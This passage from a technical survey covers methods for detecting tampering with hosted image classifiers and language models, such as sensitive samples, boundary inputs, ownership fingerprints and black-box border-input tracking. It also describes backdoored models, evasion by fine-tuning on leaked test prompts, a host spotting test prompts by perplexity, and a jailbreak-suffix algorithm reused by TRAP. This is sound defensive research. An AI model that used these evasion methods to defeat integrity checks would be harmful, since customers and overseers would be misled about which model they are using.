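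One way to account for the direction of the weight change is to assume it in advance. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) describes the network, the sensitive sample and the expected attack as a list of equations and inequalities. A constraint solver then returns values that satisfy every condition or reports that none exist. For a trojan, the paper assumes that the attacker raises 30% of the last layer's weights by 0.05 to 0.25 and lowers or keeps the rest, and the solver searches for an image whose logit rises by at least 1 under that change. The solver doesn't need gradients, and it accepts conditions that gradient ascent handles badly, such as a fixed original label or a permitted region with an irregular shape.

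The method scales poorly because each ReLU can be on or off, so every additional unit doubles the number of cases the solver may have to examine. Docena and colleagues' basic network had 60 hidden units and distinguished stop signs from speed limit signs in 14-by-14-pixel greyscale images. The solver took 71 seconds to find a sample for it, which shifted the trojaned network's output by 7.44 percentage points. They handled somewhat larger networks by first fixing each unit in the state it usually takes on the training data, then releasing the least predictable units one at a time. Even so, the solver ran out of resources on a network with 180 hidden units. The method also has to be set up again for each type of attack, and a negative result for one type doesn't rule out the others.

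Docena and colleagues also dispute He and colleagues' claim that their method guarantees zero false positives. The guarantee assumes deterministic inference, meaning that the same weights and input always give the same output. But the customer computes her reference answers on her own machine, and the cloud may use different hardware or a different compiler. Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so a different order of operations gives slightly different results. These differences alone could change the label of an input near a tie, and a search for inputs sensitive to tiny weight changes may well favour inputs sensitive to rounding errors too.

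Docena et al. therefore raise an alarm only if the probability changes by at least one percentage point. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, which they treat as a harmless difference between platforms, changed the outputs for their samples by at most 0.004 points, so the threshold easily distinguished it from tampering. Their networks were tiny, however, and rounding errors may add up over more layers. A threshold also requires a service that returns probabilities, because labels can only match or differ. The tester must also decide which changes to tolerate. Docena et al. accept a reduction from 32 bits to 16, while He et al. count a reduction from 32 bits to 8 as tampering.

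Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input by fitting a statistical model to the values of S found so far and using it to choose the next input to try. It needs no gradient with respect to the input, so it avoids the second derivatives. In *NeuralBO*, Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta (2023) applied such a method to a classifier of handwritten digits, after shrinking the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 7 by 7 to make the search manageable. They made 1,000 altered versions of the classifier by adding noise to every weight, and eight of their samples detected nearly 90% of them. The tampering was fairly crude, since it lowered accuracy from 93% to about 88%, and eight ordinary images would have exposed at least a third of such changes. The method still needs white-box access, because computing S requires the weight gradient.

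### A cheaper objective for language models

The original method is impractical for language models because second derivatives take too much memory and time when a model has billions of weights, and because comparing each answer with a single recorded one doesn't allow for sampling. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting. The model's owner needs the weights to build the test prompts, whereas a user can find border inputs with queries alone. Anyone can then run the test through a text interface if they can split the returned text into the model's tokens.

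The last layer of a language model is a matrix multiplication that turns a hidden state h into logits. By the formula for a last layer with logit outputs, the weight gradient has length √d · ‖h‖, where d is here the number of logits. Since d is fixed, Bai and colleagues drop it and maximise ‖h‖, the length of the penultimate layer's output, which requires only first derivatives. Their equations represent the prompt as a list of continuous numbers that gradient ascent can adjust freely. An interface accepts only whole tokens, and the equations leave out the step that converts the numbers into tokens.

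Bai and colleagues argue that a long h also means high sensitivity to the earlier layers, because they prove that the sensitivities of any two layers stay within constant factors of each other. The proof assumes that the model's normalisation layers preserve the length of every vector up to a fixed factor, but these layers are designed to bring vectors to a standard length. The constants also multiply from layer to layer, so in a deep model they may be too far apart to guarantee much. Their experiments are more convincing. When they raised the sensitivity of the last layer of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, the sensitivity of the other layers they measured and of the whole model also rose.

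They also compared the ESF shortcut with the full objective, which uses the gradient of all the weights, on a backdoor trained into the last three layers of the same model. Prompts optimised on the full objective detected the backdoor in 62.2% of trials with one prompt and 100% with five, compared with 47.6% and 99.6% for ESF. For LLaMA-3-8B, generating a prompt took about 17 minutes and 105 GB of memory with the full gradient, and about 5 minutes and 66 GB with ESF.

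Bai and colleagues state that their detection theorem covers random isotropic weight changes. However, their proof relies on the claim that any weight change shifts the logits by at least the length of the gradient times the length of the change, apart from a small remainder. That product is the largest possible shift, and the actual shift can be zero, as at the input (2, 1) above. The theorem is still plausible as a statement about the average over random changes, because the calculation in the previous section on direction supports it, but we can infer little from it about any particular fine-tuning run.

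### Allowing for sampled answers

To deal with sampling, the owner records the 50 most likely tokens at the first position of the original model's answer to each prompt. The checker later sends the prompt and concludes that the model has been altered if the first token returned isn't among those 50. Services often use top-K sampling, which draws only from the K most likely tokens, so if K is 50 or below, the original model can't produce a token outside the set. This avoids false alarms but makes the test less sensitive, because a fine-tuned model's probabilities may change considerably while it still returns a token from the set.

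When several prompts are used, a single output token outside its prompt's set raises an alarm. Bai and colleagues pick prompts whose hidden states lie far apart. They choose the first at random, then repeatedly add the prompt that is farthest from its nearest already chosen neighbour. This serves a similar purpose to the neuron cover for image classifiers, but uses distance instead of a count of active units.

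They tested the method on two Qwen models, two LLaMA models and Mistral 7B, which have between half a billion and 8 billion weights. For fine-tuning they used 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and for the backdoors they added a trigger to a tenth of these examples. They made ten altered copies for each kind of change. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates among the five models.

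| Change | One prompt | Five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 72.0–100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 56.2–80.0% | 99.8–100% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 45.6–95.2% | 100% |
| Backdoor, all weights | 76.4–100% | 100% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 62.8–86.6% | 99.8–100% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 47.6–95.8% | 99.6–100% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 55.6–81.2% | 99.6–100% |
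| Quantisation to 8 bits | 43.4–66.2% | 99.2–100% |

As with the image classifiers, the change that rounds the weights least is the hardest to detect. The lowest detection rate with one prompt, 43.4%, is for the 8-bit version of Qwen-2.5-7B. Five independent prompts with that success rate would detect the change 94.2% of the time, and the five that Bai and colleagues selected reached 99.4%. Choosing prompts by distance seems to account for much of the difference. Two randomly drawn prompts detected a backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B in 61.6% of trials, and two that were far apart detected it in 88.2%. Two independent prompts would have detected it in about 72.5%, so random pairs evidently tend to miss the same changes.

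Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. A single prompt exposed a switch to another family, such as from Qwen to Mistral, in at least 99.8% of trials. A switch from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one was harder to detect. One prompt exposed it in 66.6% of trials, and five prompts exposed it in 99.8%.

### False alarms, leaks and unnatural prompts

The recorded set protects against false alarms only if the service samples no more loosely than the owner expected. When Bai and colleagues let the unaltered model sample from its 100 most likely tokens, they reported a false alarm rate of 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. These rates are hard to reconcile with their rule, because a test that raises an alarm on any one of five prompts can't produce fewer false alarms than a test that uses only one of them. The figures would make sense if they were swapped, since five independent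 prompts with a rate of 2.8% each would give about 13%. Some services don't limit the number of candidate tokens, so their false alarm rate could be higher still.

One prompt detected the backdoor in the last three layers in 98.2% of trials when the service sampled from only its ten most likely tokens, but in 59.8% when it sampled from the top 50. This is surprising because the tokens near the bottom of the altered model's list seem the most likely to be new. Fine-tuning may push a few new tokens to the very top, so that sampling from more tokens mostly adds old ones.

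An attacker who obtains the prompts can fine-tune the model to evade them. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the attacker had half of the prompt pool and fine-tuned the model until none of those prompts detected anything when used singly. The other half still worked, with a slight drop in detection. In a similar experiment by He and colleagues, the attacker's extra training made the remaining samples more effective. Both results support keeping some inputs in reserve.

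A host may not need any leaked prompts, because the optimised ones are easy to recognise. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary Alpaca text scored 20.29 on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and the optimised prompts scored about 5.6 million. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so the model assigns these prompts a lower probability than it would if it treated every token as equally likely. A host could detect such text and send it to a stored copy of the original model.

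Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the objective that keeps the prompt close in meaning to an ordinary starting text. This lowered perplexity to 65.79, but it also lowered the detection rate, to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five. Spreading the 20 altered tokens over a 100-token text lowered perplexity further, to 42.67, with about the same detection rate. That perplexity is still twice that of ordinary text, but real users also send typing errors, code and fragments, so a filter strict enough to block these prompts might also block many legitimate requests.

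A successor from largely the same group, *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), replaces the yes-or-no test on a recorded set with a hypothesis test, which compares the observed answers with what the unaltered model would produce by chance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a natural measure of the difference between two output distributions. The owner can't compute it in advance without knowing the altered weights, so Hu and colleagues derive a first-order substitute from the gradient of the output's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. The objective is meant to give high sensitivity while keeping false positives under control, according to the talk abstract in Underline's *EMNLP 2025* (2025), a catalogue of conference recordings. The false-alarm rate is therefore part of the design, whereas ESF controls it only by assuming that the service samples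 from no more than 50 tokens.

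## Inputs near a classifier's decision boundary

When a service returns only a label, an input can reveal a small weight change only if the model scores its top two classes almost equally, as in the two-weight classifier.

Adversarial attacks can be used to find such inputs. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. That perturbation always ends on the decision boundary, because one that went further would be larger than necessary. A tester can run the same kind of algorithm and stop just before or just after the label flips, since she needs an input near the boundary, whether or not the model labels it correctly.

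In the cat-and-dog classifier with logits 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, a fast gradient sign step of size ε lowers the margin at (0.6, 0.5) from 0.3 to 0.3 − 6ε. The last column of the table shows how far the first weight, which is 2, would have to move to change the label.

| ε | Input | Margin | Label | Weight change that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.3 | Cat | −0.5 |
| 0.049 | (0.551, 0.549) | 0.006 | Cat | −0.011 |
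| 0.25 | (0.35, 0.75) | −1.2 | Dog | +3.4 |

Stopping the attack just short of the boundary makes the input about 46 times as sensitive to this weight. The input at ε = 0.25 is an adversarial example, but it is less sensitive to the weight than the input the attack started from.

### Markers for label-only services

Le Merrer and Trédan call their test inputs markers. Their WGHT method selects ordinary images whose classification changes when random noise is added to the weights, and BADV is a version of the fast gradient sign method with a short step. Both methods need the original weights to build the markers, but only the model's output labels to run the check. They tested sets of 100 markers on three digit classifiers, which they altered by quantisation, pruning, fine-tuning and watermarking. Watermarking here means further training that teaches a model chosen answers by which its owner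 can later recognise it.

Fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label under any of these alterations. On a recurrent network, up to 79.1% of BADV's markers changed label after pruning and 86% after watermarking. WGHT did best on the simplest of the three networks, where about half of its markers changed label after fine-tuning and 38.5% after pruning. It did worst on the recurrent network, perhaps because that network is more stable under direct changes to its weights. If each marker has an independent 38.5% chance of changing label, ten markers expose a change with 99% probability, while reaching the same probability with ordinary images at a 2% rate would take 228 of them.

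Pictures of random black and white pixels came second overall, although they aren't designed to lie near a boundary. Le Merrer and Trédan explain that training fixes the boundaries only where there are data. An attacker who wants to preserve accuracy must also keep those parts roughly in place, but can move the rest freely. Trojaning a digit classifier changed the labels it gave to about 45% of the random pictures, compared with 5% of ordinary images.

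Le Merrer and Trédan also looked for the point where their method stops working. They pruned one classifier with a rising threshold, setting every weight below it to zero. At a threshold of 0.004, accuracy had changed by 0.02 percentage points, but none of the 100 WGHT markers had a new label. At 0.003, the weights had changed but accuracy had not, and the researchers found no test image with a new label, so no markers chosen from those images could have exposed the change. On five larger image classifiers, with 4 million to 144 million weights, WGHT's markers changed label after pruning up to 15 times as often as ordinary images did. The researchers tested BADV only on digits.

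### Ties among several classes

BADV finds the boundary between two classes. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, argue that inputs are more sensitive where more classes tie. Their method, IBSF, starts from an ordinary image, takes its K most likely classes and maximises their partial entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over those K classes

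It uses projected gradient ascent and limits the total change to the image, as an adversarial attack would. For K of three or more, H is highest when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. For K = 2, H is highest when the top two classes have the same probability, about 37%, which leaves about 26% for the others.

Bai and colleagues offer a proof that sensitivity grows with K, the number of tied classes. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the predictions before and after the weights change, and assume that the change shifts each probability by zero on average. The cross-entropy then reduces to the entropy of the original prediction, which is log K at a K-way tie. However, the cross-entropy would have the same value if the weights had not changed, so the proof does little to show that a larger K makes changes easier to detect.

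A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. At an exact K-way tie, the class whose logit rises the most after the weight change becomes the new label. If the change favours none of the K classes, the old label stays with probability 1/K, so the input exposes the change with probability

1 − 1/K

This is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Real inputs should do somewhat worse, because they lie slightly to one side of the tie.

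The measurements fit this pattern. Bai and colleagues used three image datasets and six kinds of tampering, with ten altered models for each kind. One of the hardest changes to detect was an attack on CIFAR-10 that redirects the prediction for a chosen image. A single IBSF input detected it in 35.7% of tests at K = 2 and in 65.2% at K = 10. With five inputs, IBSF detected every change in the experiments when K was more than 8 for CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, and more than 6 for ImageNet.

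At K = 2, IBSF was slightly worse at detecting trojans than the sensitive samples of He and colleagues, by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on the traffic signs. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the trojans' heavy changes to the last layer, because sensitive samples respond strongly to such changes. IBSF overtook sensitive samples as K increased. It also takes much less computation, because the gradient of the entropy with respect to the pixels needs no second derivatives. For an image classifier with 307 million weights, generating one IBSF input took 8.4 seconds, compared with 193 seconds for a sensitive sample.

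Inputs on which all the classes tie should be the most sensitive, but a smaller number of tied classes, K, helps if some inputs leak. There are many different sets of K classes, so the inputs spread over many parts of the boundary. Bai and colleagues simulated an attacker who generates 1,000 IBSF inputs and trains the tampered model to keep the original labels on all of them. Those inputs stopped detecting anything, but the detection rate of a separate set that the attacker hadn't seen fell by only about 10%.

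### Levelling the whole distribution

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, aim for a tie among all n classes. They took the idea from training, during which a network repeatedly learns and forgets certain images. The network's predictions for these images are unusually even, so Yin and colleagues alter ordinary images until their predictions are even too. They minimise the weighted variance of the class probabilities,

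D = Σᵢ pᵢ (pᵢ − 1/n)²

by repeating a small step against its gradient:

x ← x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D)

The published formula has a plus sign, which would increase the variance, but the stated goal is to reduce it.

The method uses the full probabilities and their gradient with respect to the pixels, although its name includes "decision-based", a term usually used for methods that see only labels. Someone without the weights would have to estimate that gradient. Doing so by changing one value at a time in a CIFAR-10 image takes at least 3,072 queries per step, and the method may run for 10,000 steps, so a single input could require more than 30 million queries. Only the later check works with labels alone.

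Yin and colleagues fine-tuned four classifiers and counted how many of 100 such inputs changed label. The table shows the results alongside 1 − 1/n, the fraction we would expect to change if each input were exactly tied among n classes and fine-tuning favoured none of them.

| Dataset | Classes | Expected at an exact tie | Measured | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 90% | 80% | 0.06% |
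| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 2.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99% | 89% | 6.13% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99.5% | 53% | 3.83% |

Adding very small random noise (standard deviation 0.0001) to every weight of the digit classifier also changed the labels of 82% of these inputs, but of none of the ordinary test images. Pictures of pure noise never changed label on this classifier, even after fine-tuning, so the success of random pictures in Le Merrer and Trédan's experiments seems to depend on the network or the type of noise.

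The poor result on TinyImageNet may be due to its 200 classes. Equalizing the probabilities with a small change to one image appears to get much harder as the number of classes grows. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar levelling procedure for 1,000 rounds on three networks. Afterward, the coefficient of variation of the logits (their spread divided by their average) was 0.07 with 10 classes, 4.46 with 43 and 41.95 with 102.

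### Pairs on both sides of a boundary

Gao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by reducing the problem to two classes. They add a layer that turns the n class outputs into two, with weights generated from a customer's secret key. They then build the test inputs in two stages:

1. Starting from random pixels, they bring the two new outputs towards a tie while making the logits large.
2. They move the image in tiny steps until its label flips, and keep the last image before the flip and the first one after it.

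The two inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary, like the points (1, 1.99) and (1, 2.01) in the two-weight classifier, so a shift of the boundary in either direction can flip one of the labels. The large logits are meant to make the output more sensitive to the weights, just as the two-weight classifier's output is more sensitive at (2, 4) than at (1, 2).

Steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting (SDBF) combines the same two aims by equalising the top logits while keeping them large. In tests by Hoque and colleagues, IBSF and SDBF did about equally well, so large logits made at most a small difference there.

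Gao and colleagues compared their pairs with random pairs of inputs built by the method of Yin and colleagues. They counted a detection if either input in a pair changed label.

| Dataset | Backdoor: bracketing pair | Backdoor: random pair | 8-bit rounding: bracketing pair | 8-bit rounding: random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.59% | 86.13% | 44.67% | 54.67% |
| Traffic signs | 92.61% | 73.66% | 79.33% | 82.00% |
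| Flowers (102 classes) | 99.20% | 47.60% | 49.33% | 64.00% |

Bracketing helps a great deal against backdoors, but bracketing pairs do worse than random pairs when the weights are rounded to 8 bits. Gao and colleagues suggest that random pairs do better because they test two independent places, while both inputs in a bracketing pair test the same place. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two labels would always flip if rounding moved the boundary by more than the tiny gap within each pair, and on CIFAR-10 neither label flipped in more than half of the cases.

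The result is also odd because the pairs detected 77.56% of changes on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning with a learning rate of one billionth, which should move the weights much less than rounding does. Many updates would be too small to register in 32-bit numbers. Some detections may therefore come from other quantities that change during training, such as the running averages in normalisation layers.

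With the extra layer, the check also requires more access to the model. The layer takes the outputs for all n classes as input, so the customer needs either a service that returns all of them, not just the top class, or a host that runs the layer for her.

### Searching without gradients, and training on modified copies

*PublicCheck*, the query-only method by Wang and colleagues, searches the latent space of a generative model, where a short list of numbers describes each image and a decoder turns the list back into pixels. The method changes these numbers until the image reaches the boundary between two classes. These changes alter whole features of the image, which can make the result conspicuous. For example, Bai and colleagues reproduce a *PublicCheck* image of a wolf with a distorted eye.

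In experiments by Bai and colleagues, *PublicCheck* performed about as well as IBSF at K = 2, as we would expect if both look for ties between two classes. At K = 10, a single IBSF input detected the attack on a chosen image 2.3 times as often as a *PublicCheck* input on CIFAR-10, 1.9 times as often on the traffic signs and 1.5 times as often on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues also doubt that building inputs without the weights is useful in practice, since the owner has the weights. This is a good argument for owners, but it doesn't apply to customers who rent someone else's model.

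MiSentry accounts better for how models actually change, because it optimises its inputs against a collection of modified copies. WGHT has a similar aim, but it selects from existing images and uses random noise to imitate tampering. Training on realistic modifications could help with the problem of direction, because the search favours inputs where those modifications move the boundary, rather than inputs that would merely react to a random change. However, the user needs the weights and has to guess which modifications to include, so the inputs may miss tampering that the collection doesn't include.

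Sensitivity can make a test easier to evade: Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest host recognises highly sensitive queries more easily.

### Fingerprints that identify a stolen copy

An owner who suspects a competitor of running a stolen copy of her classifier needs an ownership fingerprint that survives fine-tuning and pruning but doesn't match a classifier that someone else trained independently. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) looks for inputs that are near the decision boundary but not on it. Any modification to the classifier would change the labels of inputs on the boundary, while most good classifiers give the same labels to inputs far from it.

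IPGuard starts from an image that the classifier assigns to class i and picks another class, j, as the target. It then uses gradient descent to minimise

ReLU(zᵢ − zⱼ + k) + ReLU(max zₜ − zᵢ)

where the maximum is over all classes t other than i and j. The first term is zero once the target's logit leads that of the original class by at least k. The second is zero once no third class is ahead of the original one. The search stops when both are zero, so k sets the minimum distance from the tie, measured in logits.

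The owner tests a suspect classifier by sending it 100 of these inputs and counting how often it returns the recorded label. She needs the weights of her own classifier to build the inputs, but only the suspect's labels to run the test. Cao and colleagues made copies by fine-tuning, retraining and two kinds of pruning, and compared them with independently trained models.

| Dataset | Altered copies | Lowest match among copies | Independent models | Highest match among them |
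|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 71% | 80 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 99% | 80 | 2% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 90% | 10 | 1% |

Any threshold between the lowest match among copies and the highest among independent models separates the two groups perfectly. The 71% came from a copy that had lost 7/16 of the filters in most of its layers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the independent models included 50 networks with the owner's architecture and nearly the same accuracy. These differed from the owner's model only in their random starting weights, yet they hardly ever matched it.

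The independent models give a different label because IPGuard changes the image only slightly. They still assign it to its original class, while the owner's classifier and its copies give the target label. The test therefore identifies the owner's classifier and its descendants by the error they share.

Fine-tuning all layers of the CIFAR-10 classifier left its labels for all 100 IPGuard inputs unchanged. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, fine-tuning changed about 80% of the labels of their inputs. The networks and training settings differ, but so does the inputs' distance from the decision boundary, where classes tie, and this difference is by design. Both methods use gradients to push an image towards other classes. Yin and colleagues stop at the boundary so that they can use the labels to detect changes to the model, whereas IPGuard continues well past it to identify whose model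 it is.

The best distance is a compromise, because raising k makes altered copies match more often but eventually makes independent models match more often too. Cao and colleagues measured how well each value of k separated the two groups and found that the score rose and then fell, though on ImageNet it had not begun to fall at k = 200. A lead that large means the softmax gives the original class almost no probability. "Near the boundary" therefore means that a small change to the image would cross it, even if the classifier is confident.

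Standard adversarial attacks are less suitable for this purpose. Images from the fast gradient sign method often fooled unrelated classifiers in the same way, and one independent network on CIFAR-10 matched 78% of them. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, separated the groups as well as IPGuard did, but it took about 20 minutes per ImageNet input, compared with 76 seconds for IPGuard. IPGuard is faster because it doesn't minimise the change to the image.

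A thief may also train a new network on the stolen model's outputs, which copies its behaviour but not its weights. Cao and colleagues did not test this case, but Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021) designed conferrable adversarial examples for it. These are meant to fool only the original model and models derived from it, whereas ordinary transferable adversarial examples fool many models. Lukas and colleagues train a group of derived models and a group of independent ones, then search for images on which only the derived models return the target label.

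### How far from the boundary to go

IPGuard did much worse in later tests. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ownership fingerprints using 200 queries per test, 120 altered copies and 120 independent models. It reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches the fingerprint better than a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is the complete separation that Cao and colleagues found. IPGuard's AUC ranged from 0.471 to 0.823, depending on the dataset and the network.

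The new tests included distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one's outputs, and adversarial training, neither of which Cao and colleagues had tried. Adversarial training is a particular problem for this kind of fingerprint because it teaches the copy to classify altered images correctly, which removes the errors that identify it. On one digit classifier, IPGuard's AUC after adversarial training was 0.067, meaning independent models nearly always matched the fingerprint better than the copies did.

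Geng and colleagues return to the points where all classes meet, but stop a set distance away. They optimise each image until the classifier's probabilities are close to

1/C + τ for the target class, with the rest shared equally among the others

where C is the number of classes. Suppose that there are ten classes and that the target has a probability of 55%. If a single rival has the other 45%, the target leads by 10 percentage points. If nine rivals have 5% each, it leads by 50. Spreading the remaining probability thus gives the label more protection against a change in the weights without making the classifier any more confident in it.

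IrisFP then adds small perturbations to each image to make variants with other target labels, so that a suspect model has to reproduce a pattern of five answers. It also tests these groups of images on nine altered copies and nine independent models, and keeps the groups that best distinguish the copies from the independent models. Its AUC ranged from 0.854 to 0.963 and was higher than IPGuard's in every setting. The comparison somewhat favours IrisFP because IPGuard uses no reference models, while IrisFP selected its inputs using copies made by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, which were also three of the six changes in the final test. IrisFP still had difficulty identifying adversarially trained copies, with an AUC of only 0.545 on TinyImageNet.

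The two uses of boundary inputs correspond to different values of the parameter τ. At τ = 0, the target distribution is uniform, as in Yin and colleagues' method, and almost any modification to the model could change the label. With a larger τ, changing the label takes a larger modification, but if τ is too large, the input may no longer be specific to the owner's model.

Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) applied the same principle to language models in a method called TRAP. They ask a model for a random number and append a suffix, a string of tokens optimised to make that model return a number chosen in advance. The optimisation uses the model's weights and an algorithm that other researchers developed to bypass safety training. The suffix should not steer other models towards the chosen number. If their answers were three random digits, they would match it once in 1,000 queries on average.

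A suffix used to identify a model should make the chosen number much more likely than any other output, so that it still works after small changes to the model. Detecting those small changes requires prompts for which the most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

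## Finding near-tied prompts through an API

A customer who can only access a language model through an API can't build test prompts with ESF or TRAP, because both need the model's weights. She can still find near-tied prompts by querying the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which sends short random prompts several times each and uses only the first token of each answer. It keeps the prompts that get more than one first token in response, which are called border inputs. A later shift in those first tokens suggests that the model has changed.

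### Ties at low temperature

Suppose two tokens tie for the highest logit and a small weight change raises one of the logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%. At temperature 0.01, the softmax divides the logits by 0.01, so the shift becomes 1 and the probability rises to 73%. A tester who knows which token to watch and accepts a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a miss needs about 430,000 answers at temperature 1 and about 45 at temperature 0.01.

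B3IT's developers use a signal-to-noise ratio to measure how detectable a weight change is. Let h be the direction in which the weights move. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes with one row per token and one column per weight, so Jh is the rate at which each token's probability changes as the weights move along h. This is the signal. The noise comes from sampling, because the tester receives single tokens and has to estimate the probabilities from them. The Fisher information, I, measures how precisely one answer determines those probabilities. The ratio combines the two:

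SNR²(h) = (Jh)ᵀ I (Jh)

For a small weight change of length ε, n answers and a false alarm rate of 5%, the best possible test misses the change with a probability of about

Φ(1.645 − ε√n · SNR)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Doubling the ratio therefore cuts the number of answers needed to a quarter.

In a language model, the softmax simplifies the ratio to

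SNR²(h) = Var(d) / T²

Here dᵢ is the rate at which the weight change moves the logit of token i, and the variance weights each token by its probability. If only two tokens have appreciable probabilities, p and 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p)D², where D is the rate at which the gap between their logits changes. SNR² divides this variance by T², so lowering the temperature would raise it if p stayed fixed. But if one token leads, lowering the temperature also pushes that token's probability towards 1, and p(1 − p) then shrinks much faster than T². At an exact tie, p stays at one half, so SNR² grows as 1/T². The table gives SNR² for D = 1.

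| Gap between the top two logits | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact tie) | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 24.9 | 1,966 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.005 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

According to the main theorem in the B3IT paper, as T approaches zero, SNR goes to zero if the prompt has a single top token and to infinity if two or more tokens tie. The table also shows that for a near tie, SNR is highest above the lowest temperature. With two tokens, it peaks when T is about 40% of the gap.

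The theorem requires only that the weight change not move all the tied logits by the same amount, and the proof shows that almost every direction of change meets this condition. The direction therefore matters less than it does for sensitive samples, because any difference between the tied logits, however small, breaks the tie. The result holds for any weights, so a tester can use it without access to them.

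### Searching for ties and checking them

B3IT has four steps:

1. Collect strings that the model's tokeniser encodes as a single token, since short prompts cost least.
2. Send each string three times at the lowest available temperature, and keep it if the answers differ.
3. Send each kept prompt 50 times and record the answers.
4. Later, send each prompt a few more times and compare the new answers with the record.

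If the tokeniser is secret, as with Claude, the tester starts with strings that are single tokens in most of the known tokenisers.

Requesting up to three answers per string takes the fewest requests unless more than 75% of the strings produce ties, but it saves very little over requesting two. If one string in a hundred has a two-way tie, finding a tie takes about 400 requests with a limit of two answers per string, 399 with three and 456 with four. These figures assume that the tester moves on to the next string as soon as two answers differ.

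In theory, the later comparison can be very simple. A prompt with k tied tokens returns each of them with probability 1/k and never returns anything else, so the tester could raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm with n recorded answers and m later ones is at most

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ + k(1 − 1/k)ᵐ

For two tied tokens, 50 recorded answers and three later ones, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The three later answers therefore miss one of the two tokens a quarter of the time, which triggers a false alarm. With five such prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%.

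The experiments therefore replace the strict rule with an average. For each prompt, B3IT computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each token. If an evenly tied prompt hasn't changed, three new answers split two to one in 75% of cases, for a distance of 1/6, and agree in the other 25%, for a distance of 1/2. If the tie has collapsed to one of the two tokens, the distance is always 1/2, and if a new token has taken over, it is 1. An unchanged tie can't be reliably distinguished from a collapsed one using a single prompt, but it can be by averaging over five, because an unchanged model reaches an average of 1/2 only if each of the five prompts returns a single token all three times, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

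Using several prompts also protects against missing a change that barely affects one of the ties. In the experiments, five prompts with ten answers each did better than one prompt with 50 answers, at the same cost.

### Why exact ties occur

If logits were real numbers with unlimited precision, two of them would practically never be equal. B3IT's developers attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to inference that varies from one run to the next.

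Language models often compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. If the software picks the highest logit at temperature zero and breaks ties by a fixed rule, this rounding alone would produce the same token every time. The variation must then come from small numerical differences between runs, which put one token ahead in some runs and the other ahead in the rest.

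Ties found in this way therefore depend on the serving system as well as on the weights. In one search, B3IT's developers found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. Across all the services searched, a border input at one provider had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one at another provider of the same model, compared with 1.07 times for different models. If about one prompt in a hundred is a border input, only two or three border inputs in a hundred carry over to another provider of the same model. Collecting only three answers per prompt misses some ties, which lowers the measured overlap, but hardware and software probably account for much of the difference between providers.

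A provider that made inference fully repeatable would remove a source of false alarms, but it could also remove the varying answers that B3IT uses to recognise a tie at temperature zero. The tester could then raise the temperature slightly, which makes border inputs easier to find but less sensitive.

### Results on small, controlled changes

TinyChange is a benchmark that makes slightly altered copies of an open-weight model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built it for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) because earlier tests used only a few arbitrary changes, so nobody knew how small a change each method could detect. For each model, it applies ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, two kinds of pruning and random noise, at strengths that vary by powers of two. The weakest fine-tuning is a single step on a single conversation.

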